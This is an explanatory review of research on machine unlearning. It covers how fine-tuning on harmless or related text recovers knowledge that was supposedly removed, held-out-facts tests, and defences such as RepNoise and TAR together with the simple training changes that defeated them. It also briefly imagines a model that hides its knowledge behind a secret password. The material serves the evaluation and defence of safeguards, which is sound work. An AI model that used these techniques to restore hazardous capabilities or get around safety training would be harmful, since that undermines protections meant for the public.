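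Researchers trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and then had it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose atypical aeroplanes because a classifier can usually recognise an ordinary one it has never seen, so its accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't show whether it trained on them. A model retrained without the 500 atypical pictures classified them correctly slightly less than half the time.

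Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on only the retain set, which contains none of those pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning did not change the retrained model's accuracy on them.

The retrained control had the same further training on the 49,500 other pictures and didn't improve, so the unlearned model's improvement must come from traces of the 500 pictures left in its weights, rather than from getting better at recognising aeroplanes in general. The control also indicates that successful removal should leave accuracy near 50%. A method that pushed accuracy to zero would be hiding information rather than removing it. When the attack included 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes, the control's accuracy on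 the rest rose slightly as well, which gives an estimate of how much such an attack teaches a model.

The experiment used no forgotten data, but it was large. The attack went through the retain set ten times, or almost half a million pictures counting repeats. Few attackers would have a developer's own retain set. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced it with pictures the model had never trained on, the recovery was somewhat weaker.

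### Why is so little data enough?

Hu and colleagues attribute benign relearning to associations between related pieces of text. Unlearning lowers the probability of each token in the forget set, but it may leave the links between tokens intact, so restoring one part of a passage helps restore the rest.

Researchers trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of English first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", then applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". Although "Mark" never appeared in this text, the model became more likely to write it after "Anthony". When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it in 100% of tests after 17 steps of retraining. This fell to 23% when the pair had appeared three times, and to zero when it had appeared once.

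Other relearning texts worked less well. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, while gibberish and Japanese text ending in "Anthony" each did so in 9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that relearning works better when the text is related to the forgotten material. But form may matter more than subject, since the Japanese text contained the key name and did no better than gibberish, while the women's names shared only the form of the original lists and worked better.

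*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues for this directly. It re-examines BLUR, a benchmark on which Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) had found stronger recovery from text closer in topic to the forgotten material. BLUR's relearning sets differ in size, so one pass through a larger set means more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best score during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

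For their main experiment they had Llama-2-7B-Chat unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. They measured the similarity of two sentences *s*₁ and *s*₂ as

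Sim(*s*₁, *s*₂) = 1 − *d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|),

where *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other and |*s*| is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the set about the same authors and 0.45 for the set with the same wording.

Against all three unlearning methods tested, retraining on similarly worded questions about other people worked better than retraining on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same authors recovered no names even with long retraining, while similarly worded questions about other people recovered them within a few steps. This is striking because questions about the same authors can contain the names the model is supposed to recover.

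Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the stock phrases in the answers. Unlearning had mainly suppressed phrases such as "The full name of the author is" and had less effect on the names that follow. Retraining on the same phrase restored both the phrase and the names. When they had GPT-4o rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning, retraining no longer recovered the names after 50 unlearning steps, and the model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors.

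TOFU suits this explanation unusually well because its questions follow rigid templates and each target is a single name, whereas hazardous biology papers have no such template. The three relearning sets in BLUR's version of WMDP have similarity scores from 0.18 to 0.22, a range too narrow to show much about the effect of syntax.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked at the weights instead of the training text. They measured how far unlearning had moved the model, using the L2 distance ‖*θ*_U − *θ*_P‖₂, the square root of the summed squared differences between the unlearned weights *θ*_U and the original weights *θ*_P. Methods that barely moved the weights were the easiest to reverse. They also tested linear mode connectivity, which means checking the accuracy of blended models with weights

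*θ*(*α*) = (1 − *α*)*θ*_P + *α θ*_U

as *α* goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, fine-tuning has no barrier to cross on its way back. They found no barrier for SCRUB, one of the methods that relearning fully reversed, but a clear one between the original model and the model retrained from scratch.

How far a method moved the weights predicted its resistance to relearning better than connectivity did. One method designed to create a barrier did create one, but it moved the weights only a little and resisted relearning less well than methods that moved them further. Adding random noise to all the weights and then repairing the model on the retain set was among the most resistant methods. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

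Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied where unlearning and relearning change the inside of a language model. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and used principal component analysis to rank directions by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, while each of the remaining, minor components accounts for very little. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

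Their mathematical model of the process gives the recovered share along component *k* as roughly

1 − exp(−*c σ*_k² *T*),

where *σ*_k² is the variance along that component, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. A component with a hundredth of the variance would need a hundred times as many steps to recover equally. On this formula alone, minor components are slow to recover, not immune. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that an attacker could not reliably rebuild them even with unlimited steps, because the updates along these directions average out across a batch. Both arguments rest on a linear approximation of training.

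They then built Minor Component Unlearning, which removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They attacked it by training on 80% of the forgotten facts and scoring the other 20%, as in Deeb and Roger's held-out facts test. Adding it to RMU alone lowered the post-attack score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped more in combination with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. Their best combination scored 31.6% after the attack, compared with 37.2% for the same combination without the new method and 57.6% for the original model. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random components instead gave 36.9% and 37.6%, so the choice of components mattered.

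Topic and syntax are rival explanations of which text will reverse unlearning. Explanations based on weight distance and minor components concern what unlearning changed, and they are compatible with either. Xiao and colleagues' analysis assumes that the relearning text shares its dominant components with the forgotten text, and a repeated sentence template could plausibly be one way this happens. A tester who chooses relearning text by topic alone may therefore produce a weak attack.

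### Defences built with relearning in mind

Sharpness-aware unlearning, from Fan and colleagues (2025), tries to make a model hard to relearn by preparing it for small changes to its weights. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, build their own method, PRISM, on the same idea. With a forget loss ℓ_f that is low when the model has forgotten and a retain loss ℓ_r, the sharpness-aware objective is

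min_*θ* [ max_{‖*δ*‖₂ ≤ *ρ*} ℓ_f(*θ* + *δ*) + *γ* ℓ_r(*θ*) ].

The inner maximisation searches for the change *δ* to the weights, no larger than *ρ*, that most undoes the forgetting. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that the model still forgets after that change. In practice, a single gradient step approximates the inner search. The constant *γ* sets the importance of the retained material.

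The weakness is that the objective protects the model only against weight changes up to the radius *ρ*, and an attacker who trains for longer can move the weights further. Fan and colleagues' attacks to recover biology knowledge used at most 20 examples and 15 training steps.

Yan and colleagues found that the method could also fail without any attacker. When they combined it with NPO to unlearn the Harry Potter books, the model's score on the material it was supposed to keep fell to nearly zero after enough unlearning steps. They report a similar collapse when they ran a relearning attack on the combination. This is a serious failure, but a collapse of general ability doesn't show that the forgotten knowledge came back, and a low score from a broken model isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed.

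Xiao and colleagues provide more direct evidence about larger attacks. Their test trains the model on most of the forgotten facts. Sharpness-aware training sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but the model often lost some of its general ability.

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from a different diagnosis. They suspect that ordinary unlearning installs one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so that relearning any part of it switches the mechanism off for everything. Their remedy is to unlearn in stages. With the forget set divided into parts A, B and C, the developer

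1. unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C;
2. unlearns A and B while keeping C;
3. unlearns all three.

The model has to suppress A separately at the first stage, while B and C are still intact. If an attacker later makes the model relearn C, A should stay suppressed.

The layered method worked in only one direction. Qian and colleagues tested it on Zephyr-7B, using RMU on WMDP, and attacked the model with multiple-choice questions from one part at a time. After relearning C, the model scored 26% on A, compared with 43% under ordinary RMU. After relearning A, it scored 50% on C, compared with 45% under ordinary RMU, so an attacker who had the first part did slightly better against the layered version. A developer would therefore have to guess which part attackers are least likely to obtain and unlearn that part first.

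A stronger attack also undid some of the protection. When Qian and colleagues retrained the model on C using raw text instead of multiple-choice questions, the score on A rose from 26% to 36%, still below the 50% that the same attack reached against ordinary RMU. They discovered that raw text worked better only because the layered model had resisted the first attack, so a defence tested against only one kind of attack may be weaker than it appears. They didn't test the method against unrelated text.

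### How far to trust a short test

Developers have little excuse for skipping a few-shot relearning test. Thirty steps of LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model need little computing power, and the tester doesn't have to handle hazardous material. If fine-tuning on harmless text restores most of the lost score, the capability was not removed.

A negative result is much harder to interpret because many details of the test can hide a recovery. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, success fell again after more than 40 steps of relearning, and Yoon and colleagues also saw scores peak partway through a run, so a tester who checks only at the end may miss the peak. Yoon and colleagues also found that LoRA recovered forgotten names faster and more completely than full fine-tuning, although it needs less compute. A careful tester would therefore vary the text, its format and the type of fine-tuning,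 and report the highest score from any step.

Fan and colleagues' result applies only to attackers who stop early. At the pace of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, someone with the same hardware could run nearly 3,000 steps in an afternoon, about 200 times as many as in Fan and colleagues' experiment, and could try again the next day with different text.

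## Was the knowledge recovered or taught again?

When a tester fine-tunes an unlearned model on the material it was supposed to forget, the model's score may rise only because it learned the material again, so even perfect unlearning could look like a failure.

Testers can reduce this risk by training on only a few examples, but that limits them to weak attacks. Deeb and Roger wanted to train on hundreds of facts without revealing any of the answers they would later test.

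### Training on some facts and testing on others

To tell whether knowledge was recovered or taught again, Deeb and Roger use facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The tester splits a set of such facts at random into two parts, T and V, and the developer applies unlearning to both. The tester then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and scores it on V. Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, or RTT.

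Training on T can bring back V because the developer suppressed both in the same way. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to avoid answering questions on a subject correctly, training it to answer some of them may remove that tendency for the rest.

By Deeb and Roger's definition, removal means zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. High accuracy on V shows that the mutual information is not zero, while accuracy near chance suggests that it is low. They write the developer's problem as a contest with an attacker:

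*U*\* = argmin_*U* max_Attack E_(*V*,*T*) [ Accuracy_*V* ( Attack_*T* ( *U*_*T*∪*V*(*θ*) ) ) ].

Here *θ* is the original weights and *U*_*T*∪*V*(*θ*) is the weights after the developer has unlearned both T and V. The attacker may use the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and the score is the attacker's accuracy on V, averaged over random splits. The attacker chooses an attack to maximize this score, and the developer chooses an unlearning method to minimize it. RTT is only one possible attack, so the best attack may recover more.

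Deeb and Roger built four datasets and split each into parts of 157 questions. They used four parts (628 questions) as T and one as V.

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU covers many academic subjects, which they regrouped into ten categories with little overlap. Four served as T, one as V and the other five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of about 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
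- Random Birthdays pairs randomly generated names with randomly generated birth years.

Llama 3 8B, the main model in the experiments, had learned the facts in the first three datasets during pretraining. It couldn't have known the birthdays, so it learned those through fine-tuning.

They then tried to remove the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, and by training the model on false statements made from the wrong answer options. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained tasks fell by no more than 5% of its original value. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and scoring, because a method should remove a fact regardless of how the question is asked.

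For the attack, they tried six learning rates, went through T six times, and kept the best score. They averaged the results over two choices of V, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points.

### How much came back

All three methods failed on the facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger measure this with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT).

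The rate was at least 88% for every method on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped.

On Years, retraining on T still restored high accuracy on V after RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained tasks to 25%. RMU therefore failed to remove the facts even when it was allowed to damage the model's other abilities.

The recovery rate makes recovery look larger than it is, because a model that knows nothing still gets some questions right. Suppose the original model scores 64% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 58%. The recovery rate is 58/64, or 91%. But a model that guessed at random among four options would score 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 39% even though it recovered nothing. Subtracting chance from both scores corrects for this:

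(58 − 25) / (64 − 25) = 85%.

With the same original score, a recovery rate of 88% would become about 80% after the correction. This doesn't change the conclusion about these methods, but the correction matters a lot when a paper reports a recovery rate of 40% or 50%.

Chance may also be too low a baseline. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses chance, 25%, as a stand-in for the score of a model retrained without the WMDP material, and notes that a retrained model would probably score at least that high. If such a model could reach 35% by sensible guessing, the corrected figure in the example would fall from 85% to 79%.

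### Checking the test against known cases

The held-out facts test could go wrong in two ways. Training on T might teach the model something about V, or it might fail to expose knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger could check for both errors with the birthdays, because they controlled what the model had learned.

To check for new learning, they ran the attack on a model that they had never taught the birthdays. Their best result on V was 31.2% accuracy. Guessing would give 25%, and some of the difference may be luck because they took the best result, so training on T teaches the model little or nothing about V. Siddiqui and colleagues used an image classifier retrained without the forgotten pictures for the same purpose.

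To check whether they were missing knowledge that remained after unlearning, the researchers built a model that they knew still contained it. They taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and did the unlearning in the second half, so the birthdays were still in the weights. The retain set consisted of other people's random birthdays, so the model had to withhold particular people's birthdays and keep giving those of others, rather than stop answering all questions about birthdays.

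After unlearning, the model scored 35% on the birthdays it was supposed to forget and 82% on the ones it was supposed to keep. Retraining on T quickly raised its score on the first group to 83%. The test can therefore expose knowledge that has been hidden fact by fact, at least in this artificial case.

### Are invented facts easier to remove?

When Deeb and Roger unlearned the birthdays in the ordinary way, without freezing any layers, the result was very different. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Since the original model can't score more than 100%, the models unlearned with those methods must have scored below 35% on V, close to the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the birthdays. The same two methods had failed on all three datasets of facts from pretraining.

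An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite result for birthdays, with retraining recovering the information. The dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birth years. Deeb and Roger found the mistake after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result reversed when they fixed it. In a correction to Roger (2024), *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, they warn that tests on invented facts taught by fine-tuning may overestimate how well unlearning works. They add that they have seen this in only one dataset, although it was consistent across several runs.

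According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), most studies of unlearning in language models fine-tune a model on controlled data and then make it unlearn that data. TOFU, which uses invented authors, works this way, and *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a standard testbed. A developer who wants to remove weapons knowledge has a different problem, because the model learned that knowledge in pretraining. *PULSE* (2025) objects to TOFU and MUSE on the same grounds.

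*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares the two kinds of knowledge directly, in models that handle images and text. It compares real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. During unlearning, the models lost the invented knowledge, which came from fine-tuning, much faster than the real knowledge. This supports Deeb and Roger's suspicion, but it measures how quickly a model forgets, not whether the knowledge can come back.

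Teaching the invented facts also makes it hard to tell how much the unlearning itself harms the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that the fine-tuning required by TOFU and MUSE substantially lowered a model's score on an instruction-following test before any unlearning had started.

It isn't clear whether the birthdays were easy to remove because they were invented or because the model learned them by fine-tuning. In the discussion under Roger's post, one commenter argues that random facts are unconnected, so a model stores each one separately and retraining on T doesn't restore the others. Someone points out in reply that the exact years of historical events are also largely unconnected, yet they came back about as readily as the facts in WMDP and MMLU. If the lack of connections were the main cause, the years should have been harder to recover than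 the facts in those two datasets.

One way to settle this would be to put invented facts into the pretraining data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) released models pretrained on text with inserted biographies and other passages, along with matching models trained without the insertions. A tester could unlearn some of the biographies and use the matching model as a control.

Invented facts sometimes come back after unlearning. Yoon and colleagues recovered the names of TOFU's fictional authors within a few steps of retraining, and RMU failed to remove the birthdays. If a method fails on TOFU, there is little reason to trust it to remove facts learned in pretraining, but success on TOFU is weak evidence that it can.

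### Can a test supply the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many tests put information into the model and then count it as recovered. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each fictional author in TOFU, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so it had no knowledge of these authors to recover. Its score on the held-out questions still rose significantly.

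Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the benchmark. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B scored more than 63% on TOFU's multiple-choice questions without any training on the authors, which suggests how much a model can guess. One question is about how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels, and a wrong option mentions Japanese gardens. A model that learns to reject such options will improve on questions about any author. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general.

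This objection applies to the held-out facts test whenever T and V share patterns that help a model guess. Deeb and Roger's control rules out a large effect for the birthdays. They had no control for the other datasets, because Llama 3 had already learned those facts in pretraining. Models pretrained on filtered data could serve as the control for biology.

Feng and colleagues make a similar case against optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues had used a 100-token prompt, optimised on fewer than ten examples, to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. With four options per question, specifying the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes roughly

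1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits, so in principle the answers could fit in the prompt.

But the calculation doesn't show that the answers were there, and it is hard to see how a search that used fewer than ten questions could have found the answers to the others. Feng and colleagues support the calculation with an experiment. They overfitted a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to the biology questions, then used that copy to optimise a prompt on seven of them. The prompt raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, which they take as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge. It could also have helped the model use biology it had learned in pretraining, since this model had not gone through unlearning and already scored well above chance.

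Their results on answer formats are a more serious problem for existing tests. A tester can score either the model's most probable letter (A, B, C or D) or the answer it writes in its own words. With the optimised prompt from the earlier attack, the unlearned model scored 53.9% on letters and 26.3% on written answers. Fine-tuning also restored the original accuracy when they scored letters, but restored much less of it when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. An attack can apparently restore a model's ability to choose the right letter without restoring its ability to state the fact. Deeb and Roger scored only multiple-choice answers, so their results don't show how much the retrained models could state in their own words.

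Relearning tended to need fewer training examples when they were in the same format as the text the developer had used for unlearning. A tester who doesn't know that format may therefore run a weaker attack than they otherwise could.

Feng and colleagues propose that testers limit how much information an attack can add, report that limit as an "injection budget", and score models in the formats people will use. The held-out facts test follows the intent of the first recommendation because it keeps the answers to V out of the training data, but it doesn't measure how much T helps with guessing.

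### Models that resist the same retraining

Newer results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that the effect of training on T depends on how the developer unlearned the answers to V. If the training taught the model those answers, it should do so whichever unlearning method was used. The table gives accuracy in their held-out facts tests on Llama-3.1-8B, before and after retraining. The last row combines their Minor Component Unlearning with CIR.

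| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, no retraining) | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 29.0% → 69.0% | 25.1% → 57.0% | 46.1% → 64.0% |
| RMU | 26.7% → 49.8% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| Minor Component Unlearning with CIR | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The models in the last row went through the same kind of retraining as the others and stayed close to chance, while their MMLU scores fell by less than 1.5 percentage points. So the large recoveries in the other rows probably came from knowledge left in the weights. Retraining may still add a little, since the biology model unlearned with gradient ascent finished above the original. That is a good reason to compare an unlearned model with an original that has also been retrained, as Deeb and Roger did.

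The models in the last row might simply be hard to fine-tune. Xiao and colleagues therefore tried a second attack, training each unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on T. Gradient ascent failed completely again, but their own method held at 28.0% on biology and 28.7% on cybersecurity. The main weakness is that the datasets are small. Xiao and colleagues scored the models on only a fifth of their 144 biology questions, or about 29, so small differences between methods mean little.

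Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, explain why the older methods fail. Unlearning a fact also damages general knowledge that the fact depends on. When they had a small model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the fact about Paris. Training on other facts repairs the shared knowledge, and the original fact comes back with it.

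Sondej and Yang tested this in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed only what the model had unlearned after its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They therefore attribute Deeb and Roger's results to the 5% damage limit used in that work. The two limits are not directly comparable, because Deeb and Roger limited the fall in accuracy rather than the rise in loss. A stricter limit would not have been enough to make the older methods work, either. When Sondej and Yang applied a 0.1% limit, measured on Wikipedia text, to the older methods in their comparison, the best of them lowered accuracy by only one percentage point.

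They also suspect that some of the remaining recovery is guessing. In the 21 cybersecurity questions where the attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven. The sample is very small, but the result fits Feng and colleagues' warning about spurious correlations.

### What the held-out facts test can miss

The test depends on the unlearning having suppressed T and V through a shared mechanism. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, such as a different layer. Retraining on T would then restore access to the facts in T but leave those in V hidden. Their stress test covered facts that a model hid selectively, but not facts hidden by separate mechanisms.

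A model could also pass the test while keeping the knowledge if its defence makes fine-tuning difficult. The discussion under Roger's post describes an extreme case, in which a model answers questions about the supposedly removed facts only when the prompt contains a secret password. If the model also resisted fine-tuning, it would pass the test even though anyone with the password could still get the facts. According to the same discussion, no known defence resists fine-tuning that well.

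Another commenter worries about the opposite error, where a model fails the test even though the facts are no longer in its weights. If someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap might be so distinctive that a little related training would let the model fill it in. The reply is that an attacker might work out the facts from the gap in the same way, so the failure would still be concerning. Under the definition of removal as zero mutual information, a gap that reveals the facts also means the removal was incomplete.

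The most important limit of the held-out facts test concerns skills. A tester can split facts into independent parts, but Deeb and Roger see no easy way to do this for an ability such as coding, because practising some programming tasks makes a model better at others. In a more optimistic post, Roger suggests that developers could make a model unlearn the knowledge a skill depends on, such as Python syntax, in the same way as other facts. For now, WMDP-Deduped leaves out skill-based questions, so a model could pass the test and still do the tasks those questions measure.

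## Why did claims of resistance to long fine-tuning fail on re-testing?

Some researchers try to stop fine-tuning from making a model misbehave, even when someone has the weights and plenty of data. RepNoise and TAR are the two such defences that outsiders have re-tested most closely, and Qi and colleagues broke both with small changes to the original tests.

### Pushing harmful text towards noise

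RepNoise is closer to a protection for refusals than to unlearning, although its designers describe it as removing information. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) count a defence as viable if the attacker would need more training steps than their budget allows.

They argue that raising the loss on harmful answers isn't enough, because this mainly changes the last layers and leaves useful information in the activations of earlier ones. RepNoise adds a term that pushes the activations for harmful text towards random noise in every layer:

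loss = ℓ_stability + *α* ℓ_noise − *β* ℓ_ascent.

Here ℓ_stability is the ordinary loss on harmless text, ℓ_noise measures how far the activations for harmful text are from random noise, and ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term is subtracted. The constants *α* and *β* weight the last two terms. When Rosati and colleagues froze the early layers during the defence training, the defence didn't work at all.

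The RepNoise paper tested its defense by fine-tuning defended and undefended copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates. A classifier scored the replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that higher learning rates, more data, or a different collection of harmful questions could still defeat RepNoise. The last limit is serious because attackers choose their own data.

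### Attacking the model during training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents TAR, a method that repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that it stays safe after the attack. Unlike RepNoise, the main version of TAR targets knowledge, so it bears directly on capability removal.

The developer first applies an unlearning step similar to RMU. The second stage is a loop. In each round, the developer fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how safe the result is, and then goes back to the weights from before the attack and changes them so that the same attack would do less damage. In symbols, the developer looks for

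min_*θ* { *λ*_TR · E_(attack ∼ *A*_train) [ *L*_TR( attack(*θ*); *D*_TR ) ] + *λ*_retain · *L*_retain( *θ*; *D*_retain ) }.

The weights are *θ*, and attack(*θ*) is what they become after an attack drawn from the training set of attacks, *A*_train. The tamper-resistance loss *L*_TR is low if the attacked model is still safe on the hazardous text *D*_TR. The retain loss *L*_retain is low if the model still works on ordinary text, and the two *λ*s set the balance between the losses. Computing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps is impractical for a large model, so TAR approximates this by calculating the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones.

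The choice of *L*_TR matters a great deal. When it was chosen to maximise the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack proceeded normally. Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximise entropy, which aims to keep the model's next-token predictions as close as possible to a uniform guess after an attack. This worked much better. In one test the attacker's loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps, while the attack succeeded in fewer than 20 steps against a model unlearned with an older method.

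On the WMDP biology questions, TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 24.0%. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, compared with 57.7% for the RMU model. TAR also lowered the score on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the removed knowledge, from 67.3% to 54.9%.

### Two versions of TAR's claim

The claim about 28 attackers and 5,000 steps comes from the first version of the paper. The attacks ran for 1,000 steps by default, and only some ran for 5,000. That version also reports that TAR did not resist LoRA, which two of the 28 attackers used.

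The more modest revised version lists 26 attackers for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, with 500 steps as the default. Tamirisa and colleagues ran each attack three times with different random seeds, and the average biology score after the attacks rose to 35.2%. They again concede that TAR is weak against LoRA, and add that it is vulnerable at some learning rates. The difference between the two versions probably explains why the table in *Deep Ignorance* gives 500 steps for TAR while Qi and colleagues cite 5,000.

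### Small changes to the same attacks

Qi and colleagues tested the published models within the threat models that the designers had set. They attacked only by fine-tuning, mostly with settings that the designers claimed the models could withstand. Their runs against TAR lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the claimed maximum.

The smallest change was to shuffle the training data. The original RepNoise code used the examples in a fixed order, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled them, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the new results, so Rosati and colleagues had reported a real outcome, but only one of several possible ones.

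The same thing happened with TAR. Its designers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times with the designers' code, the best run of each exceeded 60%.

A defence that fails only some of the time gives little protection, because an attacker can keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is

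1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each run has a 20% chance of success (*p*), an attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs and an 89% chance in ten. A tester who reports a single run, or the average of several, will miss this increase.

TAR's designers later found that their own tests had missed the variation because a standard software library had ignored their chosen random seeds and used its default instead. The test attacks therefore presented the data in orders already used in the model's defence training. With the fault corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps whatever the order, then varied from run to run.

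The training software also affected the results. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, instead of the designers' custom code. They kept the data and main settings the same, though the two programs differed slightly in details such as which tokens count towards the loss. With the Hugging Face trainer, RepNoise failed consistently and the attacks on TAR became more reliable. Real attackers are more likely to use this standard trainer than a research group's own code.

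Changing the learning-rate schedule made the attacks on TAR even more reliable. One of the original attacks sometimes failed with a 30-step warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from a very low value. It succeeded consistently when the warm-up lasted 100 steps and the learning rate then declined gradually.

Qi and colleagues found this change by looking at how TAR stopped the attacks that failed. In the first few steps, the gradients were enormous and the loss shot up, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. A gentler start avoided the spike. TAR's protection may therefore come largely from making fine-tuning unstable at the beginning, which an attacker can counter with ordinary methods for stabilising training.

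Tamirisa and colleagues report a limitation that fits this explanation. When TAR kept the model's score on hazardous knowledge low after an attack, its score on general knowledge was low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker ends up with a broken model. But it also makes the low hazardous score poor evidence that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

Qi and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing the dataset. They fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text covering knowledge that TAR was designed to preserve, and the model's score on the hazardous questions still largely recovered. Like the few-shot tests on RMU, this suggests that the hazardous knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed. However, a language model had sorted the biology texts into those to forget and those to keep, so some hazardous material may have been among the texts to keep.

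The last change required no training. The first published TAR model scored no better than chance on the biology questions in the standard format. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o or a person identify which option it had chosen. Its score rose to more than 45%. TAR's designers traced the weakness to hazardous content that had slipped into the data for preserving normal behaviour. They removed that content and published a second model without the weakness.

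### Damage to the rest of the model

The second TAR model gained this robustness but became less fluent. Qi and colleagues asked the original model and both TAR models 100 ordinary biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?" They then used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure the perplexity of the answers, which is higher for less fluent text. Perplexity was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the second, which often answered with nonsense.

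They also ran both models on a wider set of benchmarks than the designers had used. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
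| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

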